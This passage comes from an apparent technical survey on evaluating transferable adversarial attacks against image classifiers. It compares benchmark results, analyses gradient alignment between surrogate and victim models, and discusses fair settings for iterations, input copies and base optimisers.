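| SGM | 21.62% | 7.74 | 1.22% |

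LinBP fools the most models on average, but SGM does much better on the pooled model and at fooling all 18 models. The ranking changes because the victim models have different architectures, with LinBP doing better on convolutional and spiking networks and SGM on transformers.

The average number of models fooled is the sum of the success rates on the individual victims. The 18 printed rates add up to 8.21 for LinBP and 7.72 for SGM, close to the figures in the table. Because the measure is an average, success on many similar victims can outweigh failure on a few different ones. It also includes the surrogate, which adds almost a full model to every count. Without the surrogate, PGD fools about 3.2 of 17 models, or 19%. Another entry in the benchmark gives VMI, a variant of MI, an average of 0.06 models from the Inception v3 surrogate. This looks like a misprint, because fooling the surrogate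 alone should contribute nearly 1.

The pooled model can label an image correctly even when most of its members are wrong. Suppose 12 of 18 models each give a different wrong label with near certainty and the other six give the true one. The average probability is then 33% for the true label and less than 6% for each wrong label, so the attack fails. This may partly explain why LinBP fools 46% of the individual models on average but fools the pooled model on only 13.44% of images. The pooled score favours attacks that lead different models to the same wrong label.

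The pooled model's result also depends on what the evaluator averages. Yu and colleagues describe it in one place as an average of logits and in another as an average of probabilities. Suppose there are only two classes, and one of three models favours the true label by 20 logit units while the other two favour the wrong one by 3 units each. The average logits favour the true label by about 4.7 units, so the attack fails. The average probability of the true label is only about 36%, so under that method the attack succeeds. When logits are averaged, a single model with an unusually large output scale can determine the result even if all the others favour a different label.

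Counting only images that fool all 18 models removes the effect of averaging, but makes the score depend heavily on the most resistant model. An attack's score cannot exceed its success rate on that model, which for both LinBP and SGM is ViT-L, at 2.74% and 4.78% respectively. Adding one highly resistant model could bring every attack's score close to zero, and the score would no longer distinguish an attack that fools 17 models from one that fools none. The counts are already small enough that the rates need confidence intervals. SGM's 1.22% is 61 images out of 5,000, and PGD's 0.10% is five.

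Reporting both the average number of models fooled and the share of images that fool every model gives some idea of how transfer varies from image to image. If an attack fools 50% of ten victims on average, every image might fool five of them, or half of the images might fool all ten and the rest none. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated expected transfer separately for each source image. Very few images reached 0.8 for untargeted attacks, and none exceeded 0.6 for targeted ones, where the mean was 0.02.

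Readers can calculate any label-based score if the evaluator publishes each model's label for every image before and after the attack. The interest class rank also requires the position of the true or chosen label, and α1 and α2 require the full outputs.

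## Choosing the surrogate and victim models

The same attack can look strong or weak depending on the surrogate and victim models the evaluator chooses. A short gradient calculation explains much of the difference and separates the factors that depend only on the victim from those that depend on both models.

### Why transfer depends on the pair

Let $g_s$ and $g_v$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the victim's loss at a clean image. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the victim's loss by about $g_v^\top \delta$. The attacker cannot see $g_v$, so they choose the $\delta$ that raises the surrogate's loss the most. With a Euclidean (L2) budget of ε, that is a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient, $\delta = \epsilon\, g_s / \|g_s\|_2$. Substituting this step gives the result derived by Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*:

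$$\Delta \ell_v \approx \epsilon\, \frac{g_s^\top g_v}{\|g_s\|_2} = \epsilon\, \|g_v\|_2 \cos\theta ,$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the victim's gradient has a norm of 2, the cosine is 0.3 and ε is 0.5, the victim's loss rises by 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.3. A direct attack on the victim has a cosine of 1 and raises the loss by 1.0. The transferred attack would need a budget of about 1.67 to do the same damage. With gradients at right angles it would do nothing, and with a negative cosine it would make the victim more confident in the true label.

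The victim's gradient norm multiplies the effect of every attack, whichever surrogate is used. The surrogate's gradient norm cancels out, so a model that is easy to attack directly is not necessarily a good surrogate.

For an L∞ budget, the attacker uses only the signs of $g_s$, so a weighted count of matching signs replaces the cosine. Suppose the two gradients have the same sign on components that make up 65% of the total absolute size of $g_v$, and opposite signs on the other 35%. The transferred attack then achieves 65% − 35% = 30% of the rise that a direct attack would.

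On ImageNet, this agreement is usually much lower. Liu and colleagues found nearly unrelated gradients in 2016, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports a similarity near zero between standard classifiers, using maps that record only whether each pixel value's gradient is positive, negative or negligible. Attacks on such models still transfer, partly because the perturbation budgets are large. Carlini and Wagner's direct attack on Inception v3 needed a change of about one brightness level, so with a budget of 16 levels, a transferred attack with one-sixteenth of the direct effect could be enough. This is a rough guide at best, because the linear approximation becomes unreliable so far from the clean image, and iterative attacks follow gradients at many points besides the first.

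### Three measurements and what they predicted

Demontis and colleagues turn the analysis into three measurements:

- The size of the victim's gradient, $S$, measures how sensitive the victim is to small changes. It uses the L2 norm for an L2 budget and the L1 norm for an L∞ budget.
- Gradient alignment, $R$, is the cosine between the two models' gradients.
- The variability of the surrogate's loss, $V$, is the variance of the loss at an image when the surrogate is retrained on different samples of the same kind of data.

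A high $V$ suggests that the attack is climbing towards peaks that exist only because of the particular training sample, so another model is unlikely to have them. Evaluators can use $R$ to compare any differentiable models, but $S$ and $V$ are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

One of their experiments used MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9. They trained two models with each of five learning algorithms, one with weak regularisation and one with strong regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. They trained the surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 images. The table gives error rates for an L2 budget of 2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The transfer figures are averages over 12 victims, including two random forests.

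| Learning algorithm | Direct attack, weak regularisation | Direct attack, strong regularisation | Transfer from weakly regularised surrogate | Transfer from strongly regularised surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine (SVM) | 100% | 79% | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 98% | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier | 100% | 100% | 21% | 43% |
| SVM with a radial kernel | 81% | 66% | 57% | 68% |
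| Neural network | 90% | 73% | 56% | 66% |

The strongly regularised version is the better surrogate in all five rows, although it is never easier to fool directly. The difference is clearest for the linear SVM, where a direct attack always succeeds on the weakly regularised version, but images built on it transfer less than a third as well as images built on the strongly regularised version.

Alignment predicted transfer well. Demontis and colleagues compared $R$ with the ratio of the victim's error under transfer to its error under direct attack. Across the pairs of differentiable models, the correlation was 0.91 at a budget of 1. On Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to a program, it was 0.69.

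These are two-class problems with small models, so the correlations may not hold for ImageNet networks. $R$ takes little compute to check there, since it requires one gradient per model and image and no attack. $V$ is much less practical, because Demontis and colleagues estimated it from ten training sets, and few evaluators have the compute to train an ImageNet network ten times.

### Transfer between families of networks

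In 2023, Yu and colleagues tested whether results on convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, hold for other designs. The study covered 12 attacks and 18 victim models. The victims included convolutional networks; vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to relate them; spiking networks, whose units fire discrete pulses; and dynamic networks, which process more regions of an image if the first result is inconclusive.

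With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, PGD fooled DenseNet-121 on 49.0% of images and the transformer ViT-B/16 on 2.3%. Both victims had labelled all the clean images correctly, so natural errors don't explain any of the difference. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are both convolutional networks with skip connections, which carry information past some layers.

Averaging the published rates within each family shows how the ranking of attacks changes. The figures below leave out ResNet-50 itself.

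| Attack | 3 convolutional | 7 transformers | 4 spiking | 3 dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 34.0% | 3.4% | 45.4% | 8.4% |
| TI | 28.8% | 4.6% | 48.1% | 26.0% |
| IR | 59.3% | 9.9% | 60.2% | 16.5% |
| MI | 52.2% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 20.1% |
| SGM | 70.8% | 16.3% | 68.7% | 23.6% |
| LinBP | 80.0% | 11.4% | 82.9% | 23.3% |

The table shows the same split between LinBP and SGM as before. TI is the best attack here on dynamic networks but does worse than plain PGD on convolutional ones, so testing only on convolutional networks would have made it look weak. On transformers, TI generally beats PGD when the surrogate is ResNet-50, but loses to it when the surrogate is also a transformer.

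The low success rates on transformers now underestimate what attacks can achieve. Wang and colleagues also used ResNet-50 and a perturbation limit of 16/255, and their 2026 benchmark includes four victim models with transformer components. In the table, VMI and GRA use gradients from points near the current image, and RAP searches for images whose loss stays high even under a further, worst-case perturbation.

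| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 11.7% | 14.4% | 15.7% |
| VMI | 70.8% | 31.9% | 47.0% | 54.5% | 53.5% |
| RAP | 87.8% | 23.8% | 40.8% | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| GRA | 84.6% | 46.3% | 61.9% | 72.9% | 70.9% |

I-FGSM succeeds almost five times as often on VGG-16 as on ViT, while GRA succeeds less than twice as often. The gap between model families therefore depends partly on the attack. The ranking of attacks also changes with the victim. RAP leads GRA by about 3 points on VGG-16 but trails it by more than 22 on ViT. ViT is the hardest of the four transformers to fool under every attack in the table, so testing on ViT alone would underestimate the attacks' success rates on the group.

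Rates from the two benchmarks should not share a table. Wang and colleagues count every mislabelled image, including natural errors, and the settings also differ. For example, PGD runs for 10 steps in one benchmark and 40 in the other. The benchmarks also rank VMI and its simpler relative MI differently. On ViT-B/16 in 2023, VMI was slightly worse than MI (5.3% versus 6.2%), but in the 2026 benchmark it is better on ViT (31.9% versus 14.5%).

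### Telling a strong surrogate from a weak victim

A high transfer rate can mean that the surrogate produces good adversarial examples or that the victim is easy to fool. Testing each of several surrogates against each of several victims can help show which. Yu and colleagues found that PGD's success rate on DenseNet-121 falls from 49.0% to 11.4% when the surrogate changes from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16. On a spiking version of ResNet-34, the corresponding rates are 53.8% and 57.3%. A victim that fails this often with either surrogate is probably fragile, or was already mislabelling many of the clean images. Mislabelling is possible here because Yu and colleagues did not use the spiking networks to select the images.

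In the digit experiment, the random forests' error at a budget of 1 was between 43% and 54% with every surrogate, while the SVMs with a radial kernel stayed at 8% or below. Demontis and colleagues inspected the trees and found one that decided between 8 and 9 by whether a pixel exceeded 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Almost any perturbation spread over the whole image would cross such a threshold, so the forests' errors are weak evidence of the surrogate's quality.

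A different Li from the one behind TA-Bench proposed a score for each side of the matrix. Li, Domico and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, define a model's transmissibility from its row of results as a surrogate, and its receivability from its column of results as a victim:

$$T_{\text{trans}}(m) = \sqrt{\sum_{v \ne m} T(m,v)^2}, \qquad T_{\text{rec}}(m) = \sqrt{\sum_{s \ne m} T(s,m)^2},$$

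where $T(s,v)$ is the share of images built on $s$ that $v$ mislabels. An attacker wants a surrogate with high transmissibility, and a defender wants a model with low receivability.

The researchers tested two convolutional ResNets, one ViT and three models they call hybrids (DeiT, ConViT and Swin). All six were pretrained on ImageNet, and the researchers trained a new final layer on each for three small-photograph datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. They attacked only images that all six models labelled correctly. They used PGD at 4/255 because many attack success rates reached 100% at 8/255. The paper's normalised scores for CIFAR-100 are as follows:

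| Models | Transmissibility | Receivability |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Hybrids (average of three) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| ResNets (average of two) | 0.59 | 0.96 |

ViT appears to be both the best surrogate and the hardest victim, but its average as a surrogate is inflated. Each surrogate's average excludes attacks on the model itself, as in TA-Bench, so ViT's is the only one of the six that omits the hardest victim.

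Going by the published receivability scores, ViT's transmissibility would be roughly 18% higher than a ResNet's even if all six models were equally good surrogates and differed only as victims. The actual difference is 49%, so the omission explains part of ViT's lead but probably not all of it. Testing every surrogate on the same separate set of victims would remove the problem.

The Euclidean norm also distorts the comparison between surrogates by rewarding uneven results. A surrogate that fools each of five victims on half of the images has an unnormalised transmissibility of 1.12. A surrogate that always fools two of the victims and never fools the other three has a transmissibility of 1.41, although its average success rate is 40% rather than 50%. The ordinary average is easier to interpret and should appear beside the norm.

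### Transformers as surrogates

Li and colleagues credit ViT's results to the transformer architecture, but ViT is the only model in their study that they class as a pure transformer. They class DeiT as a hybrid because it learned from a convolutional teacher. The TA-Bench study notes that DeiT-B and ViT-B have the same architecture, so any difference between them as surrogates must come from training.

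Transformers are also stronger surrogates in TA-Bench, though only under some attacks. The table gives the victims' average accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, so lower accuracy means a stronger surrogate. The combined attack is the benchmark's baseline, which uses input transformations and momentum.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| Inception v3 | 93.71% | 58.62% |
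| ConvNeXt-B | 88.32% | 33.64% |
| ViT-B | 90.28% | 32.74% |
| DeiT-B | 90.28% | 36.58% |
| BEiT-B | 89.56% | 33.72% |
| Swin-B | 94.81% | 45.24% |

ResNet-50 is the best of the ten surrogates under I-FGSM, and ViT-B is the best under the combined attack. Li and colleagues conclude that transformers generally make better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks. Their data support trying transformers first, but there are exceptions even under the combined attack. Swin-B is almost 10 points worse than ResNet-50, and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, does better than DeiT-B.

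### Shared data, related designs and changed weights

Most published transfer rates were measured between models trained on the same images. TA-Bench explicitly assumes that the attacker can obtain a surrogate trained on the victim's dataset, and the six models in the transmissibility study were all first trained on ImageNet. These rates therefore apply to an attacker who knows where the victim's training data came from. They may be too high for victims trained on private data, which probably include the commercial services that some studies attack.

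The attacker may not need much of that data. In the digit experiment, cutting the strongly regularised linear SVM's training set to a fifth lowered its average transfer only from 69% to 64%. But the remaining images came from the same collection as the victim's. To measure the effect of shared data, an evaluator could train two victims of identical design, one on the surrogate's images and one on images of the same classes from elsewhere. If that is impractical, they could include victims pretrained on a different collection and report those results separately.

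Related designs can make a list of victim models look more varied than it is. The four spiking networks in the 2023 study are conversions of two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-34, each with two calibration methods. Across all 17 victims other than the surrogate, the average fooling rate is 42.4% for LinBP and 39.5% for SGM. Without the four spiking networks, it is 30.0% for LinBP and 30.6% for SGM, so which attack ranks first depends on whether the evaluator counts converted networks as additional victims.

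Giving each family equal weight prevents a large family from determining the result, but the evaluator must then define the families. LinBP still leads, 49.4% to 44.9%, when the four families here are weighted equally, because spiking networks count for a quarter of the score instead of four seventeenths. Reporting each family's average separately keeps that choice visible.

Two models with the same name can also have different weights, so two teams can both report results for "ResNet-50" without having tested the same model. PyTorch's image library, torchvision, distributes two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50. The model labels about 76% of the validation images correctly with the older set and about 81% with the newer one, which was trained for longer and with stronger data augmentation. Code that requests the default weights loads the newer set, while older code that uses the "pretrained"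 option loads the earlier one.

No study cited here isolates the effect of changing between those two sets, but TA-Bench shows how much training can matter when the architecture stays the same. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share one architecture but were trained differently. SE, an attack that also uses predictions from a transformer's intermediate layers, reduces average victim accuracy to 35.93% with ViT-B as the surrogate, 24.70% with BEiT-B and 18.61% with DeiT-B, a spread of about 17 points. With ViT-B as the surrogate, switching from the combined baseline to SGM lowers accuracy by only about 4 points, from 32.74% to 28.80%.

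An evaluator should record the library version, the exact identifier of each set of weights and, ideally, a checksum of each weights file. Checking clean accuracy also helps, because an unexpected value often means the weights or preprocessing are wrong. If two sets of weights are in common use, the evaluator can run the strongest attacks on both to see whether the ranking of the attacks depends on the weights.

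### Surrogates that have a defence

Benchmarks of transfer attacks usually generate their adversarial images on undefended surrogates. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) argue that this has led researchers to underestimate the attacks. They tested nine attacks with both undefended and defended surrogates, using perturbation limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the victims' average error rate over the nine attacks. For defended surrogates, it shows the result for the best of the three they tried.

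| Victims | No attack | Undefended surrogates | Best defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12 undefended | 5.98% | 77.41% | 28.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 66 defended | 12.28% | 14.82% | 21.28% |
| ImageNet, 68 undefended | 24.22% | 57.43% | 32.38% |
| ImageNet, 17 defended | 28.34% | 30.04% | 32.72% |

On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate and victim were both defended or both undefended. Fenaux and colleagues estimated that using only undefended surrogates understates how well attacks work by 12.58 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet, though these figures don't describe attacks on undefended victims.

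Against the 66 defended CIFAR-10 victim models, the best attack from an undefended surrogate, OPS, causes an error rate of 16.89%. The best attack from a defended surrogate, VNI-FGSM (a momentum attack related to VMI), causes an error rate of 29.47%, which is 12.58 points higher.

The 4.22-point ImageNet figure comes from a game in which the attacker chooses an attack and a surrogate while the defender chooses whether to deploy a defended model. At equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy, the defender uses a defended model 88.27% of the time and an undefended one 11.73%, and the expected error rate is about 36.23%. If the attacker may use only undefended surrogates, the defender does best by always deploying a defended model, and the error rate is 32.01%. The 4.22 points are the difference between these two error rates, so they compare a mix of defended and undefended victims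 with defended victims only.

Against undefended victims, by contrast, undefended surrogates lead on average by 49 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet, so leaving out defended surrogates did not make the attacks look weaker in those tests.

That result does not hold at every budget. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested PGD at 16/255 on undefended victims. Images built on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled four victims 78.5% of the time on average, while images built on a standard ResNet-50 fooled three victims 6.2% of the time on average. One of the four was a standard Swin-B, which shares the surrogate's architecture. The gap remains large on ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, the two victims that are in both averages and differ in architecture from both surrogates. There, the rates are 69.7% for the Swin-B images and 5.9% for the ResNet-50 images. At 4/255, however,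 PGD images built on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled the standard ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time.

The effect of the surrogate also depends on the attack. In TA-Bench, replacing the standard ResNet-50 surrogate with an adversarially trained one reduces average victim accuracy under I-FGSM from 87.79% to 47.49%. Under the combined attack, the same replacement raises it from 35.70% to 43.00%. Because a defended surrogate can greatly strengthen a basic attack but weaken a more advanced one, using it for only one of the attacks being compared can skew the comparison.

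Some attacks also change the surrogate during the attack. LGV continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate and collects the resulting models. On CIFAR-10, undefended victims had an error rate of 95.48% on LGV images built on the most robust of the three defended surrogates, compared with an average of 28.21% across all nine attacks. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes much of the surrogate's robustness, in which case the model that LGV attacks is no longer really defended.

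### Three sources of error and four controls

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, published in July 2026, studies whether similar defences fail on the same adversarial examples. To answer that, it first identifies three ways in which a transfer test can mislead:

- A large budget may damage the image so much that models fail for reasons unrelated to any shared weakness.
- An untargeted goal may overstate transfer because any wrong label counts as success.
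- Evaluators may attribute transfer to similar architectures when it really comes from similar training.

The paper proposes four controls. The main one is an untargeted test at the smaller budget of 4/255. The second is a targeted test at 16/255, where general damage is unlikely to produce the chosen label. The third pairs a standard model with an adversarially trained model of the same architecture to see whether architecture alone produces transfer. The fourth uses only images that every compared model labels correctly before the attack.

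The table shows some of the results for a standard ResNet-50 surrogate and 500 images. Transfer rates are averages over three undefended models, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. BFA changes the loss function, AWT modifies the surrogate and OPS transforms the image.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted success on the surrogate, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
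| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 27.0% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 61.8% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 100.0% |

OPS remains first throughout, but MEF moves from fourth to second when the budget shrinks, so the small-budget test is worth running. Lower scores at the small budget do not prove that the higher scores came from damage to the image, because any attack that relies on a shared direction also weakens as ε falls, consistent with the first-order formula. PGD had the same 16/255 limit as OPS and fooled the victims on only 6.2% of images, which suggests that a perturbation of roughly that size causes few errors by itself, although PGD may use less of its budget. Adding random noise with the same root-mean-square change as each attack would directly test whether image damage explains the higher scores.

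The paper attributes the lower targeted scores mainly to reduced transfer, since many attacks still succeed on their surrogate. PGD and OPS do, but AWT reached the chosen label on the surrogate only 13.6% of the time, so it had few successful examples to transfer. All the attacks ran for ten steps, whereas Wang and colleagues allow 300 for targeted attacks. A targeted control is informative only if the attacks have enough steps to succeed on the surrogate.

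In the test of architecture, PGD transferred from the standard ResNet-50 to the adversarially trained one on 0.4% of images, and in the other direction on 5.6%, so sharing an architecture does not guarantee transfer. But even a direct PGD attack fools the adversarially trained model only 32.2% of the time, so the test does not show that architecture is unimportant for transfer between two unprotected models. Two standard sets of weights for the same architecture are a more relevant pair for comparing unprotected models.

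### A procedure for choosing the models

The evaluator should settle the model set before seeing which attack it favours.

1. State which victims the conclusion should cover. "Standard ImageNet classifiers" requires a broader set than "convolutional ImageNet classifiers", and a claim about the first cannot rest on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

2. Choose victims from each family in that group, with at least two independently trained models per family where possible. Conversions, different calibrations and several sizes of one design count as variants of one model until the results show that they behave differently.

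3. Choose surrogates from at least two families, for example ResNet-50 and ViT-B, and keep them out of the victim set. If too few models are available, leave out every white-box entry and compare two surrogates only on victims that they share. For attacks that run on only some surrogates, give the baseline's result on those same surrogates.

4. Check that every surrogate and victim is unprotected. Read the training description and look for adversarial training, input cleaning and detectors, since a familiar model name does not rule them out. If defended surrogates are of interest, run every attack on them and report the results separately.

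5. Record the architecture, exact weights, training data, any earlier training on other data, and clean accuracy of each model. Include at least one pair with the same architecture and different weights to see how much training alone affects the results.

6. Use separate victims for tuning the attacks. Li and colleagues tuned on TA-Bench's ten main models and then tested on 15 others. Their conclusions largely held, but the best result moved from SE on DeiT-B to LinBP on ConvNeXt-B.

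7. Run plain PGD and one strong attack on a small number of images. Investigate any victim that has a similar, high error rate with every surrogate, starting with its clean accuracy and its response to random noise. If nearly all attacks score close to 0% or 100% on a victim, keep it in the set and add a second budget that separates them. Removing it would make the set depend on the results.

8. Publish the full matrix with an average for each family. If one attack wins on convolutional networks and another on transformers, report both findings, and give an overall winner only with the weights that produced it.

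## Giving competing attacks equal settings

Published attacks come with different default settings, so a newer attack may look better partly because its defaults allow more computation. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the original papers on 23 transfer attacks and considered only about half of the papers' comparisons fair.

### Iterations and step size

An iteration curve plots an attack's success on a victim against the number of steps taken. Zhao and colleagues drew these curves for each kind of attack and found that three momentum attacks peak within about 10 iterations, after which more steps can lower their transfer. The three are MI; NI, which computes each gradient a little further along the accumulated direction; and PI, which looks ahead along the most recent gradient only. The drop in transfer also appears when the victim is ViT or the defended model PubDef, so it is not limited to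 convolutional victims. Attacks that transform the image, disrupt the surrogate's internal features or modify the surrogate need about 50 iterations to level off.

No single iteration count is fair to both groups, because 10 iterations stops the slower attacks too early and 50 runs the momentum attacks past their peak. For their main results, Zhao and colleagues gave the momentum attacks 10 iterations and the other iterative attacks 50.

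The curves also helped to explain why PI transfers better than NI, another momentum attack. NI looks ahead along all the previous gradients, while PI uses only one. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of gradients from 1 to 100, transfer fell. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, PI fools DenseNet-121 on 92.1% of images, NI on 87.2% and MI on 85.7%. Evaluators should check which attack a name refers to, because the "PI-FGSM" in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues is an unrelated attack that spreads excess perturbation to neighbouring pixels.

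Step size and iteration count have to be set together. An attack that starts from the clean image with step size α can move a pixel by at most αT in T steps, so it can use the whole budget only if αT ≥ ε. Ten steps of 1/255, for example, can move a pixel by at most 10/255, which is less than a budget of 16/255. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255, which reach that limit only at pixels whose gradient never reverses. With 50 steps of the same size, other pixels could reach it too. Some of the improvement seen as iterations increase may therefore come from larger perturbations. The evaluator can check this by recording the root-mean-square change at each iteration count.

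Keeping the step size fixed also reduces the computation needed for the curve, because one run of 100 steps gives every point on it if the software saves the intermediate images. If the step size is ε/T, as in many papers, each value of T needs its own run.

### Input copies

Many attacks transform the image at random before computing a gradient, so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact view of it. They can do this several times per step and average the results:

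$$\bar g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x J\big(T_j(x), y\big),$$

where $T_j$ is the $j$-th random transformation and $m$ the number of input copies. If the random parts of the gradients are independent, averaging 20 copies shrinks the typical random error by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. It also multiplies the number of gradient computations by 20.

Zhao and colleagues compared five attacks of this type:

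- DI resizes and pads the image.
- TI shifts it by a few pixels.
- SI multiplies all the pixel values by a common factor.
- VT adds random noise.
- Admix blends in a faint image from another class but keeps the original label.

The papers that introduced SI, VT and Admix used several copies per step but compared their attacks with DI and TI at one copy. Zhao and colleagues show how much this affects the comparison, using images built on Inception-v3 and tested on ResNet-50.

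| Attack | Copies per step | Success on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 65.38% |
| VT | 20 | 68.62% |
| DI | 20 | 76.46% |

VT is almost 8 points behind DI when both use the same number of copies, although it appears to be about 3 points ahead when the numbers differ. Using more copies improved all five attacks. When each attack used five copies, DI and TI did best at every iteration count and Admix did poorly.

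Zhao and colleagues attribute this order to input diversity, which they measure as the average change that a transformation makes to the logit of the model's top class. The change is 0.23 for DI, far more than for TI (0.0017), SI (0.00039), VT (0.000091) or Admix (−0.035). This fits the top and bottom of the ranking, but VT beats SI on all four unprotected victims in their main results despite a score less than a quarter as large. Admix comes last only because its change is negative, and by size alone it would be the second most diverse of the five. The negative sign may explain its rank better than diversity does, because blending in another class seems to make the original one harder to recognise.

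Li and colleagues, who built TA-Bench, tested whether VT works for any reason besides averaging gradients. VT computes 20 gradients at each iteration, so they compared it with a plain attack that averages the same number over noisy copies of the image, and the plain attack lowered victim accuracy more. They found the same for IR and for TAIG, which averages gradients along a path of altered images. They concluded that averaging over transformed inputs may matter most in all three.

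For VT, the formula points the same way. Wang and colleagues define its correction as the average gradient near the current image minus the gradient at the image itself:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla J(x', y)\big] - \nabla J(x, y).$$

The attack adds $V(x)$ to $\nabla J(x, y)$, so the second term cancels and only the average over nearby points remains.

### Does DI beat Admix?

Two large benchmarks appear to rank DI and Admix in opposite order. In the main results of Zhao and colleagues, DI fools VGG-19 on 99.1% of images and Admix fools it on 83.5%. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where DI is called DIM, DI fools VGG-16 on 71.0% and Admix fools it on 79.9%. Both use ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255.

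By elimination, the two benchmarks rank DI and Admix differently because they ran the attacks differently. The choice of victim does not explain the reversal, since DI leads on all four unprotected victims in one benchmark and Admix leads on all seven in the other. Natural errors cannot explain a gap of 9 points in one direction and almost 16 in the other either, since each benchmark tested both attacks on the same victims.

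| Setting | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 50 | 10 |
| Base optimiser | Plain iterative steps | MI-FGSM |
| Copies per step | 5 for both attacks | Not in the paper, which refers to its code |
| SI's pixel scaling inside Admix | Left out | Not in the paper |

The number of iterations alone probably does not explain the reversal, because DI stayed ahead of Admix at every iteration count Zhao and colleagues tried. Momentum is also an unlikely cause, since the ranking stayed largely the same when they added it to the attacks that transform the image.

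The number of input copies is a better candidate. The original Admix averages over several copies while the original DI uses one, and a benchmark that keeps each attack's defaults would preserve that difference. DI would then compute 10 gradients per image in the newer benchmark, compared with 250 in the older one (50 steps with five copies each).

Two other results from Wang and colleagues support this explanation. DEM, which averages gradients over several copies resized much as in DI, fools VGG-16 on 93.1% of images, well ahead of Admix. However, DEM also uses a different range of sizes, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of using more copies. VT with momentum, which they call VMI-FGSM, leads DI by an average of 3.7 points across the seven unprotected models, close to the 3.2-point lead that Zhao and colleagues found when VT used 20 copies and DI used one.

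Another possible cause is that the two benchmarks tested different versions of Admix. Li and colleagues point out that Admix normally includes SI's pixel scaling. Zhao and colleagues ran every attack with its core technique only, so their Admix blends images without scaling them. If the newer benchmark kept the scaling, it compared a combination of two techniques with a single technique. SI alone reaches 70.2% on VGG-16 in that benchmark, so blending would add about 10 points.

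The most likely explanation is the unequal number of copies. The missing scaling may also contribute, but the published results are not enough to separate the two effects. An evaluator could separate them with a small experiment of 12 runs, testing DI, Admix with scaling and Admix without scaling, each at one and five copies, with and without momentum. Running each for 50 steps and also saving the images after step 10 would show the effect of the number of iterations without extra runs.

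### The base optimiser

Many attacks change one part of the procedure and leave the rest to a base optimiser such as I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. A change that helps a weak base may not help a strong one. TA-Bench tested this by running the same techniques on plain I-FGSM and on a combined attack that adds noise, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the input, and uses PI's form of momentum. The table gives the victims' average accuracy over all ten surrogates at 8/255, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

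| Technique | Added to I-FGSM | Added to the combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.58% | 42.42% |
| TAP | 91.25% | 51.54% |
| FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% |
| ILA++ | 79.85% | 41.50% |
| NAA | 72.65% | 42.60% |

Like FIA and NAA, TAP attacks the surrogate's internal features, and ILA++ strengthens an existing perturbation's effect on them. NAA improves plain I-FGSM but makes no useful difference when added to the combined attack. FIA improves I-FGSM by 11.5 points but makes the combined attack nearly 12 points worse. Testing FIA only on I-FGSM would show a real gain but miss the harm to an attacker who already had the combined attack.

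I-FGSM is also a very weak baseline. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) chose it as the baseline in *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* because it has no feature designed to improve transfer, and they treated a higher score as a sign of a better attack. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, every other gradient-based attack, including single-step FGSM, scores higher than I-FGSM on average.

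Wang and colleagues report that several later gradient-based attacks do not outperform VMI-FGSM, a stronger baseline from 2021. VMI-FGSM averages 54.6% over the seven unprotected victims, and 10 of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it score lower. These include AI-FGTM (31.5%), which adapts its step size and replaces the sign function with a smoother one, and AdaMSI-FGM (37.7%), which adapts its step size and momentum.

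Wang and colleagues see this as evidence of unfair comparisons in the original papers. It shows that the newer attacks are not the strongest available, but their ideas may still be useful, because VMI-FGSM, with 20 noisy copies per step, computes about 20 times as many gradients as an attack that computes one per step. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM do not appear to need extra gradients, so MI-FGSM is a fairer comparison for them. MI-FGSM averages 34.3%, which AdaMSI-FGM improves on slightly and AI-FGTM does not.

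### Combining techniques

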